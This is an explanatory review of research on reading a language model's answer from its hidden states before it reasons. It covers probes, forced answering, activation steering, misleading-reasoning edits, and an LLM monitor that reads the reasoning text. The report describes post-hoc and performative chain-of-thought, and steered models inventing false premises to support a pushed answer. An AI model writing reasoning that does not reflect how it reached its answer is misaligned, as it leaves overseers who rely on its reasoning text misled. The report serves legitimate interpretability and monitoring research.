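# Why some answers can be read from a language model before it reasons and others cannot

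## What it means to read an answer before the reasoning is written

A large language model can write out its reasoning before it answers a question. It processes the question before it writes the first word of that reasoning, and researchers can inspect the numbers this produces inside the network. For some kinds of question, these numbers are enough to predict the answer the model will give many sentences later. For other kinds, the numbers inside the network are little help in predicting the answer until the reasoning is nearly complete.

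One question asks what the term "New World Order" meant and offers four options, A to D. Another, a chained sum, gives A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2, and asks for A. To solve it, one has to find C = 3, then B = 5, then A = 6, because each value depends on the one after it.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) put the history question to DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model trained to reason at length. Right after the question ended, a small classifier they had trained on the model's internal numbers gave option B a probability above 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the classifier's confidence did not change.

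Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave sums of the second kind to Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. Before the working began, their best classifiers got A right in 18.1% of cases, B in 22.6% and C in 50.6%. During the working, all three figures reached 100%. The model solved every problem, so difficulty does not explain the low early figures.

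### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and sends that list through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B). Each layer updates the list, partly by drawing on the lists at earlier tokens. The list at a given token and layer is called a hidden state. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so no hidden state before the question's last token can reflect the whole question.

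The model uses the top layer's hidden state at the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one. This run through all the layers is a single pass. The model then adds the new token to the text and runs again. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, but every later pass can use a result written into the text.

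A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) used the term for "a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps" and got models to write such steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. After reinforcement learning, models like DeepSeek-R1 write these steps without examples. Direct answering means answering without a chain of thought. In this report, the final answer is the answer the model ends up giving, right or wrong.

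### Three ways to read an early answer

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from hidden states, leaving the model itself unchanged. The simplest kind is a linear probe at one position. It takes a hidden state $h$ and computes

$$\text{predicted answer} = \arg\max\,(W h + b),$$

where $W$ holds one row of learned weights for each possible answer and $b$ is a learned offset. The answer with the largest total wins. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equation with the training set. Their "before" figures are the best result at any position and layer ahead of the working, which makes them generous.

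An even simpler method works when there are only two possible answers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, averaged the hidden states of training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", subtracted the average for those it answered "no", and used the difference as a direction. A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and that direction. They took the reading at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the chain of thought. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, also worked from one position at a time, but used a small nonlinear network that feeds into the model's own output layer.

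An attention probe pools many positions. The version in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which Boppana and colleagues adopted, has two learned vectors, $q$ and $v$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(x_s \cdot q)}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$. Its product with $q$ determines the token's weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to one. Its product with $v$ is what the token contributes to the prediction. Boppana and colleagues trained these probes on randomly chosen beginnings of the model's responses, so that a single probe works at any point in the text.

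Pooling raised their accuracy considerably. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to general-knowledge questions, the attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy across all positions, compared with 31.85% for a linear probe. An attention probe trained on random labels, which gives a rough baseline, scored 28.24%. They explain the gap by saying that no single token reliably carries the answer throughout a long chain of thought. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) similarly argues that each hidden state holds a compressed and filtered version of the preceding text, so combining many of them recovers information that no single one keeps. Linear probes can still work well at a fixed position. Those of Cox and colleagues only had to work at one colon, and they did well there on most tasks, whereas the linear probe in this comparison had to work anywhere in a long text.

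In forced answering, which needs no probe, the experimenter cuts the chain of thought short and makes the model answer at once. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed the test as "early answering". To run a version of it on DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues inserted a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the opening of an answer field, and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. The model can use all of its layers, and a few extra passes, to form an answer from what it has so far. However, an abrupt cut is unlike anything the model would write itself, and Boppana and colleagues suspect that this hurts smaller models in particular. If the cut comes before the first word of reasoning, forced answering is close to direct answering.

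### Reading the scores

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the model's most common answer. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions and its final answer is B on 40 of them. Random guessing would match 25 of its answers on average, but always guessing B would match 40 without using the hidden states at all. A probe that scores 45% is therefore 20 points above random guessing but only 5 points above the majority-answer baseline.

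The figures for the chained sum are also easy to misread. Small sums do not produce all ten digits equally often, so 10% is the wrong baseline for the 18.1% score on A. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) re-tested a two-step version of the task and found that the most common sub-answer made up 20% of cases. Five of the eight models that Kudo and colleagues tested on the three-step sums score exactly 18.1% for A, as one would expect if the probes always predicted the most frequent digit. The value of A is therefore probably not readable at all before the working starts, though the value of C, which takes a single addition, does seem to be partly readable.

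For yes-or-no tasks, researchers often report AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen "no" case. If three "yes" cases score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three "no" cases score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the "yes" case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Accuracy on the same six cases depends on the cut-off, and is 83% with a cut-off of 0.3 but 67% with a cut-off of 0.7. An AUC of 0.9 therefore does not mean 90% accuracy. An uninformative probe has an AUC of 0.5 however unbalanced the answers are, so 0.69, the lowest AUC that Cox and colleagues report, is a weak signal.

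A probe shows early decodability when it predicts the final answer above its baseline, either before the chain of thought starts or in its first part. Cox and colleagues read strictly before the first word of reasoning, as do Kudo and colleagues for their "before" figures. Xu and colleagues report the first five tokens of the chain, and Boppana and colleagues follow accuracy along the whole response in steps of 5% of its length. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B wrote more than 7,000 tokens per question on average. A tenth of the way through a response of that length, the model has made about 700 more passes and can draw on the tokens it has written, so an answer that becomes readable at that point may be a product of the reasoning.

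### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A high probe score directly supports only the claim that the model's final answer is decodable. It does not by itself show that the correct answer is decodable, that the decoded information causes the final answer, or that the reasoning was unnecessary.

A model's final answer differs from the correct answer whenever the model makes a mistake. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for the two at the equals signs inside written reasoning. Accuracy was about 92% for the number the model was about to write and 80 to 90% for the true result. Kudo and colleagues trained their probes on correct values, which hardly matters for Qwen2.5-7B because it was always right, but does matter for Llama3.2-3B. When that model wrote a wrong value, the probe had often identified the correct one at an earlier step.

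Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention on the hidden state. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its tokens far ahead, although the task requires no planning. Merin tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts asking for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The model never writes the country's name, but a simple readout at the prompt's last token identifies the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on. Replacing the whole hidden state there with one from a prompt about another country did not change the answer in any layer up to the 20th. The same replacement at the city's own token, in layers 4 to 12, switched the answer to the other country's capital in 82 to 84% of prompts. The country was therefore readable at a position where the model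 did not use it. A failed probe can also mislead. Merin found that a digit copied straight from the question was present at the last prompt token of four models, although ordinary probes mostly missed it.

Even if an early answer helps cause the final one, that would not make the reasoning unnecessary. Cox and colleagues tested this directly by replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis. The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of their 20 pairings of model and task, but they sampled only questions the model had answered correctly, which tilts the test towards easy ones. When they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms, even though probes had predicted the final answers on that task almost perfectly before the reasoning was written. Early answers can also be worse. Xu and colleagues found that on almost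 all of their twelve tasks, the best early probe reading was less accurate than direct answering, and it fell even further short of answering after a full chain of thought.

### The test sets

Five sets of questions recur in this literature.

- **MMLU**: four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Boppana and colleagues used a cleaned version, MMLU-Redux, and kept 5,280 of its 5,700 questions after dropping those with known errors.
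- **GPQA-Diamond**: 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics that call for graduate-level expertise.
- **GSM8K**: grade-school maths word problems that take several steps and have a number as the answer. Xu and colleagues added wrong options to make them multiple-choice.
- **BIG-Bench Hard**: a mixed collection of tasks on which earlier language models did badly, among them logical deduction and judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible.
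- **Parity**: given a row of digits, does a certain digit occur an even or an odd number of times? Guessing scores 50%.

### What forced answering showed in 2023

Using only forced answering, Lanham and colleagues found large differences between tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each chain after every sentence, and asked for the answer at each cut. The chains were short by current standards, averaging four sentences. On three sets of school science questions (the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA), the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

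The "area" column below is roughly the share of shortened chains that led to a different answer than the complete chain did, averaged over all the cuts. Zero would mean that cutting the chain never changed the answer.

| Task | Area | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | +1.0 |
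| MMLU | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | +0.8 |

In algebra and logic, answers depend most on the reasoning, as the chained sum suggests. The accuracy changes in the last column fit less well. On LogiQA the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. Lanham and colleagues concluded that how much a model depends on its reasoning has little correlation with how much it benefits. They also replaced the chains with strings of dots of up to the same length, which gives the model extra passes without any content, and accuracy did not improve.

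How often reasoning changed the answer also depended on the size of the model and the difficulty of the problem. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the answers with and without reasoning agreed more often when the sum was easier and when the model was larger.

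## Yes-or-no judgements read at the last token before the reasoning

Forced answering gives a model a few extra passes to work out an answer, so it cannot show that the answer was already present when the question ended. A probe at the last token before the reasoning comes closer to showing this. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso used such probes in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, originally titled *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*. They tested five small models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All five are instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests, but unlike DeepSeek-R1 they were not trained to reason at length before answering.

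Every question has two possible answers. The prompt contains a few solved examples with their reasoning, then the new question, then "Let's think step by step:". The model writes its reasoning and ends with "So, the best answer is" and its choice.

The probe, a difference of means, can be written as a formula. Let $Y$ be the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", $N$ those it answered "no", and $h_i$ the hidden state at the colon of question $i$, all at one layer. The direction $d$ and the score $s$ of a new hidden state $h$ are

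$$d = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i\in Y} h_i-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N} h_i,\qquad s(h)=\frac{h\cdot d}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". Then $d$ is (2, 0). A new state (1, 1) scores 0.71 and a new state (0, 2) scores 0, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to end in "yes". A probe built from only two averages can learn little of the task by itself, so if it performs well on new questions, that is good evidence that the hidden states already separate the two answers.

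| Task | Example | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does a sentence about someone using an iPhone at Iwo Jima contain an anachronism? | near 1.0 |
| Social Chemistry (social judgements) | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | near 1.0 |
| Sports understanding | Is it plausible that Kylian Mbappe "went in studs up"? | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Logical deduction | Blue is to the right of orange, and orange to the right of black. Is black leftmost? | 0.69 to 0.88 |

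Before the model has written a word, the probe's ranking is almost perfect for anachronisms and social judgements, but for logical deduction it puts 12 to 31% of yes-no pairs in the wrong order.

### Does decodability fall as the chain-of-thought gain rises?

Cox and colleagues say that the more a task benefits from reasoning, the less readable its answers are before the reasoning. This would make sense if reasoning helped precisely where a single pass falls short. The results for each task, averaged over the five models, only partly support the claim.

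The gain from a chain of thought does not determine how well an answer can be decoded beforehand. Sports understanding and logical deduction both gain roughly 9 to 10 percentage points, but the average AUC on sports understanding is about 0.91, higher than any single model's AUC on logical deduction. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B has the largest gain of the five models and also the highest AUC, which is the opposite of what we would expect if larger gains made answers harder to decode.

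There are also too few tasks to settle the matter. Four tasks can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect inverse ranking of gain and AUC would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and two of these four are nearly tied on gain. Counting all 20 pairings of model and task does not help much, because closely related models answering the same questions are not independent tests. The AUC on anachronisms and social judgements also cannot go any higher, whatever their gains.

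A very simple readout can predict the answers to some of the four tasks almost perfectly before any reasoning, but the same readout in the same models does clearly worse on logical deduction. These results don't show which feature of logical deduction is responsible. It is the only one of the four tasks in which the model has to combine several given statements, but it is also the only one that needs no outside knowledge. The sports task also takes more than one step (identifying the player's sport, identifying the sport the action belongs to, and comparing them), although the model can look up the two sports independently of each other.

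### Changing the answer by changing the hidden state

A strong readout does not by itself show when a model commits to an answer, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out. Cox and colleagues therefore tested whether the direction they had found affects the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed its hidden states towards the opposite answer while it wrote:

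$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha d,$$

where $t$ runs over every token after the prompt. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This is called activation steering.

Steering a model hard enough in any direction can disrupt it and change its answers by accident. To rule this out, they repeated the experiment with vectors of the same length at right angles to $d$. If steering along $d$ flipped answers only by disrupting the model, these vectors should flip about as many.

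They flipped substantially fewer answers for most pairings of model and task. The original abstract reported that steering along the probe direction flipped answers in over 50% of cases. The revised abstract replaces this figure with "often", which is the safer claim to rely on.

The orthogonal vectors do not address one weakness of the intervention. The steering continues through the tokens where the model states its conclusion, so it may directly favour "yes" or "no" there without changing anything the model had settled before it began reasoning. Stopping the steering just before the closing phrase would distinguish between these possibilities, but Cox and colleagues leave that to future work. They claim that a direction available before the reasoning affects the answer, and take no position on whether steering changes an early commitment.

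### How the reasoning text changes under steering

To see how steered models got from their reasoning to wrong answers, Cox and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each wrong response contained a false premise and whether its conclusion followed from its premises.

In *confabulation*, a premise is false but the conclusion follows. When steering pushed Qwen 2.5 1.5B towards approving of "telling on people", the model equated this with whistleblowing, called it commendable and concluded it was appropriate. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Gemma 2 2B was told that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall. It correctly repeated this, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

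These two patterns suggest that steering the hidden states can change the answer by different routes. In confabulation the reasoning text changes to fit the new answer, whereas in non-entailment the text stays correct and so cannot have carried the change. Cox and colleagues also see confabulation as evidence that steering leaves the ability to reason intact, since the model has to pick a falsehood that supports the conclusion. This argument is strongest when the model is steered towards "plausible", because making a false sports sentence look plausible takes an invented fact that fits both the player and the action, while denying almost any fact will make a true one look implausible.

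However, many steered responses were badly reasoned. To check the judge's consistency, Cox and colleagues had it classify a random 200 responses a second time. In the first round, it had labelled 47 of them confabulation, 40 non-entailment, and 108 hallucination, their term for a false premise together with a conclusion that does not follow. It had labelled the other five sound, which must be a mistake, since every answer was wrong. The second round gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Hallucination made up more than half of the sample, so general damage to the reasoning probably accounts for part of steering's effect, though it cannot explain the advantage over orthogonal vectors.

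Cox and colleagues multiplied the direction by each model's output matrix to get a score for every token. On anachronisms, "impossible" was among the top five tokens for three of the five models. For the "no" direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the top tokens included "unacceptable", "prohibited" and "inappropriate" on social judgements, and "contradictory" and "conflicting" on logical deduction. Many of the other top tokens were meaningless fragments. They think the probe finds a general concept, such as impossibility, whose presence in a given question is enough to reveal the answer. Steering adds that concept to a model's hidden states at every token, which could plausibly change both the facts the model writes and the conclusion it draws.

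### Steering in reasoning models

The results were much weaker in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained to reason before answering. Its probe AUC stayed above 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than in the instruction-tuned models on the other three tasks. Even on anachronisms, steering flipped barely more answers than the orthogonal vectors did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the written reasoning and less on the model's internal state beforehand.

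Similar experiments on other reasoning models are evidence against a general rule. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied another two-way choice, in which a model either calls an external tool, such as a weather lookup, or replies without one. In Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, a linear probe read just before the first reasoning token predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 on both test sets. They then steered the models with the same kind of difference-of-means vector. At the highest strength, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the test set and the direction of steering. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions.

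One example closely resembles confabulation. A user asks for the song "Baby Shark", and the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it cannot play music. When steered towards using a tool, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100.

Qwen3-4B can run with its reasoning switched off. On one test set, steering towards a tool call flipped 62% of decisions with reasoning and 29% without, and steering away from one flipped 49% with reasoning and 18% without. Steering flipped more decisions when the model reasoned, which is the opposite of what we would expect if written reasoning protected a model from steering. But a longer response is also steered at more tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

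Architecture may explain part of the GPT-OSS result. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the sub-networks in a layer. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because they thought it needed a different technique. Before the model started reasoning, however, their probes could still predict its tool calls well. The low AUCs on sports, social judgements and logic therefore do not mean that GPT-OSS 20B never holds an answer before it reasons.

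### Removing the reasoning and replacing it

The ellipsis and misleading-reasoning tests edit the text, not the hidden states. Cox and colleagues ran both on 50 correct responses for each pairing of model and task. In the ellipsis test, only "So, the best answer is:" followed the ellipsis. In the misleading-reasoning test, GPT-5 rewrote the model's own reasoning to imply the wrong answer, using the smallest possible edits, such as adding a negation or swapping a word. GPT-5 changed only the premises, not remarks about the final answer, so the model still had to draw the conclusion.

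In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that changed when an ellipsis replaced the reasoning, and the second is the percentage that changed with misleading reasoning. Each question accounts for two percentage points.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgements | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 / 52 | 2 / 10 | 10 / 28 | 2 / 40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 / 70 | 0 / 18 | 52 / 54 | 20 / 38 |
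| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 14 / 62 | 2 / 12 | 32 / 16 | 0 / 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10 / 78 | 0 / 38 | 16 / 38 | 0 / 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 / 78 | 0 / 14 | 10 / 42 | 10 / 36 |
| Average | 7 / 68 | 1 / 18 | 24 / 36 | 6 / 32 |

Removing the reasoning barely changes the model's answers to anachronism questions, because the question alone is enough. The probe shows that the answer is already available at the colon. Misleading reasoning has a much larger effect because it contradicts what the model can get from the question. An edit might, for example, turn a statement that iPhones did not exist in 1945 into one that they did. The model treats this as its own earlier reasoning, and the conclusion that comes right after it follows the edited text in about two thirds of cases. The early answer therefore behaves like a default that later text can override.

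Social judgements can be read just as well in advance, yet misleading reasoning changed only 18% of them. So a high AUC does not predict how well an answer will withstand contrary text. This may be because a judgement about an anachronism usually depends on a single date, so a small edit can reverse it, whereas the judgement that keeping things clean is appropriate does not depend on any one premise.

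Logical deduction answers are the hardest to read at the colon, but removing the reasoning changed only 6% of them. This is partly because the test is tilted towards easier questions. The prompt also kept the reasoning in its solved examples, which Cox and colleagues think makes the ellipsis test easier than ordinary direct answering. The models may also compute the answer after the colon. The closing phrase gives a model several more tokens at which to process the puzzle through all its layers, while the probe reads one direction at one token. A low AUC at the colon means that the answer is not yet in a form this probe can read, but the model may need very little more text to reach it.

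### Forecasts that are mostly settled beforehand

The judgements so far concern matters of fact or convention. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* examines predictions about news events, such as which court will hold a musician's first hearing. The predictions come from Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models specialised for forecasting. Most prompts include several retrieved news articles, and the model replies in free text and states a probability that its answer is right.

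The main evidence comes from forcing the 32-billion-parameter version to answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, the forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. On two further sets of questions, from later news, the figures were 64% and 56%. These rates are high given that there are no options to choose from, so chance agreement is low, and that even ordinary runs give different answers to the same question. The 8-billion-parameter version gave its own most common answer in only 66% of runs at the lowest randomness setting, and less often at higher ones.

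Stated confidence changed even less. The rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the test questions (1 would mean the questions ranked in the same order both times), and 0.87 and 0.78 on the other two sets.

Probes on the 8-billion-parameter version support the same conclusion, although they predict something different, namely whether the forecast will turn out to be correct. Read at the end of the prompt, they reached an AUC of about 0.76, compared with 0.758 for the probability the model stated after reasoning. The chain of thought seems to have added almost no information for telling correct forecasts from incorrect ones.

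Reasoning mostly reinforced the answer that the 32-billion-parameter model already ranked highest, making it more probable on about two thirds of the questions. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in only 4% of cases and ended in the same wrong answer in 72%. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points on the test questions and by less on the others.

The forced pass also shows how divided the model is between candidate answers. With $p_i$ as the probability of candidate $i$ among the eight most likely, a common measure is the entropy

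$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

which is 0 when one candidate has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In the third of test questions with the lowest entropy, accuracy was 54% without reasoning and 56% with it. In the middle third it went from 35 to 39%, and in the highest from 9 to 13%. Each third has only about 100 questions, too few to tell a gain of two points from one of four. The measure is still useful in practice. A simple classifier that used entropy and similar signals to decide when to skip the reasoning saved 30 to 47% of the generated tokens without a measurable loss of accuracy.

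The prompts help explain why reasoning adds so little here. The 8-billion-parameter version was right 86 to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they did not. Much of this kind of forecasting is therefore finding a likely answer in the supplied text. When the larger model's forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the candidates.

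## General-knowledge questions compared with graduate science questions

The yes-or-no experiments used small models. Boppana and colleagues tested two much larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on questions with four options. Both models reason at length before they answer. The general-knowledge questions came from MMLU-Redux and the graduate science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

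The researchers were looking for performative reasoning, which is text written as if the question were still open when the final answer can already be predicted with high confidence from the model's internal state. The term does not imply deception. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer, and gives no extra reward for stating that answer early.

### What the hidden states reveal and what the text reveals

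Attention probes and forced answering showed how early the final answer could be predicted from inside the model. Boppana and colleagues also tested how early a reader could predict it from the text. They gave another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the question and the first part of the response, and asked which option the response seemed likely to choose. They instructed this monitor not to solve the question itself, to treat a review of the options as neutral, and to reply "N/A" if the text did not clearly favor one option.

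On MMLU, the probes and forced answering predicted both models' final answers with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor needed much more of the text. On GPQA, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved at similar rates, at least for R1.

Some GPQA answers can be read from R1 when it begins to reason, so Boppana and colleagues slightly understate accuracy at that point when they describe it as around chance. The probe and forced answering were both wrong on about 40% of the questions then, so at least one of them was right on the other 60%. Two methods that each scored 25%, the chance rate, could be right on at most 50% between them.

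The size of the gap also depends on the monitor's instructions, since a monitor told to guess on weaker evidence would have produced a smaller gap. But the instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they are unlikely to explain why the gap was so much larger on MMLU.

### The performativity rate

To put a number on the contrast, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy curves rise. They divided each response into steps of 5% of its length, smoothed the curves with a quadratic fit, and averaged the difference between the slopes:

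$$\text{performativity rate} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|,$$

where $\Delta$ is the average slope of a method's accuracy over the response. The same formula works with forced answering in place of the probe.

Suppose that on an easy set of questions, the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the response, and the monitor's rises from 45% to 95%. If the response has length 1, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, and the rate is 0.40. The monitor's accuracy improves much more because the probe's is already high at the start. On a hard set, suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 35% to 85% and the monitor's from 30% to 80%. Both slopes are 0.50, so the rate is 0.

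| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the contrast between the two kinds of question is very sharp, and both ways of measuring it agree. However, the rate measures how fast the gap between the probe and the monitor changes, not how large it is. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout would give a rate of 0, even though the text lagged behind the hidden states the whole time. R1's rate of 0.012 on GPQA therefore means that the text and the hidden states became more informative at about the same pace. They were not equally informative, since the probe and forced answering were somewhat ahead of the monitor on GPQA too.

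The contrast is smaller for GPT-OSS. Its rate on GPQA is more than half its rate on MMLU, whereas R1's rate on GPQA is about 3% of its rate on MMLU. Part of this difference may come from how the rates are measured. GPT-OSS writes shorter responses with fewer steps, which makes its curves noisier. The probes are also weak on GPQA, because Boppana and colleagues trained them on MMLU and applied them to GPQA unchanged. Averaged over all positions, the transferred probes were right 68% of the time for R1 but only 51% for GPT-OSS, and further training on about 20 GPQA questions made almost no difference. If a probe transfers badly, its accuracy stays low while the monitor's rises, so their slopes differ. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the result looks the same as if the model had settled on its answer early.

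Poor transfer cannot be the whole explanation, though. Forced answering uses no trained probe, and it still gives GPT-OSS a rate of 0.185 on GPQA. By this measure, some of the model's reasoning on graduate science questions seems performative.

### What "decodable" depends on

The MMLU result depends on pooling many positions. On R1's responses, the linear probe did far worse than the attention probe. It improved slightly in the later layers and towards the end of the response, but it never became useful. Someone who tried only linear probes would have concluded that R1's answers to general-knowledge questions could not be decoded until the reasoning was almost over.

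Training settings mattered just as much. The same attention probe on the same model scored from 25.5% to 88% with different learning rates and weight decays (a penalty on large weights). Whether an answer is "decodable" therefore depends on the probe and how well it was trained. The low early scores on GPQA would be weak evidence if they came only from transferred probes, but they are more convincing because forced answering also started low.

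### Smaller models on the same questions

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four distilled versions of R1, which are smaller Qwen2.5 models trained to imitate R1's responses. For each model, the table gives the best probe's accuracy, averaged over all positions in the response.

| Parameters | Probe accuracy on MMLU (%) |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 |
| 14 billion | 71.8 |
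| 32 billion | 73.4 |
| 671 billion (the full R1) | 88.0 |

The probe tended to read the answer earlier in larger models. In the smallest model, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the response. In the three middle sizes, accuracy started higher, stayed flat and rose late. In the full R1, accuracy was high almost immediately. This is probably because larger models store more facts in their weights and can recall answers that smaller models have to work out. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues similarly found that the larger of two models changed its answers less often after reasoning.

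The questions stay the same in this comparison, so extra steps in the questions cannot explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers are hard to read early.

However, these models differ in more than size. The full R1 has a different architecture and learned to reason through reinforcement learning, whereas the small ones learned by imitation. The probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also failed at most layers, perhaps because training was unstable, so the table shows the best of very uneven results. There is no matching comparison for GPQA, which was so hard for the small models that their answers clustered on particular letters.

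Smaller models also settle multiple-choice answers early. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, to answer after every sentence of reasoning. On about half of the multiple-choice questions, the answer a model gave before any reasoning stayed the same at every later point.

### Does "wait" mean that the answer is open?

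Reasoning models often write things like "wait" or "let me reconsider". If this were only a habit of style, it should be as common in responses where the probe is confident throughout as in other responses. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step that contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration. They also picked out the MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. For R1, 215 of 522 responses met this criterion.

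Changes of course of this kind made up 2.0% of R1's steps in the confident responses and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. Most of these steps were reconsiderations. They were about twice as common when the probe was less sure, which suggests that they partly reflect real uncertainty. The rates do not support the abstract's stronger claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, since even the most confident responses contain them at about half the rate of the rest.

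Single reconsiderations are harder to interpret. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's confidence as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of such shifts on MMLU, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA, it reconsidered less often after a shift than in stretches without one. The results also changed considerably with the size of the shift and the number of steps allowed.

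In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open models to answer after every sentence and located the sentence that most raised the model's confidence. The answer usually stayed the same after that sentence. Words such as "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after that point as before it, both on GPQA and on two sets of maths problems. A response in which the model reconsiders many times is more likely to come from an uncertain model, but a single "wait" does not show that the answer is still unsettled.

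Two of R1's responses, both to MMLU questions, show the difference. In the "New World Order" response, the probe's confidence stayed the same while R1 repeatedly reviewed the options. The other question asks what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3, for a tuple whose first item is "abcd". In Python 2 this prints "abcd", but Python 3 requires parentheses after `print`, so the line causes an error. The probe first predicted B, the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed to C.

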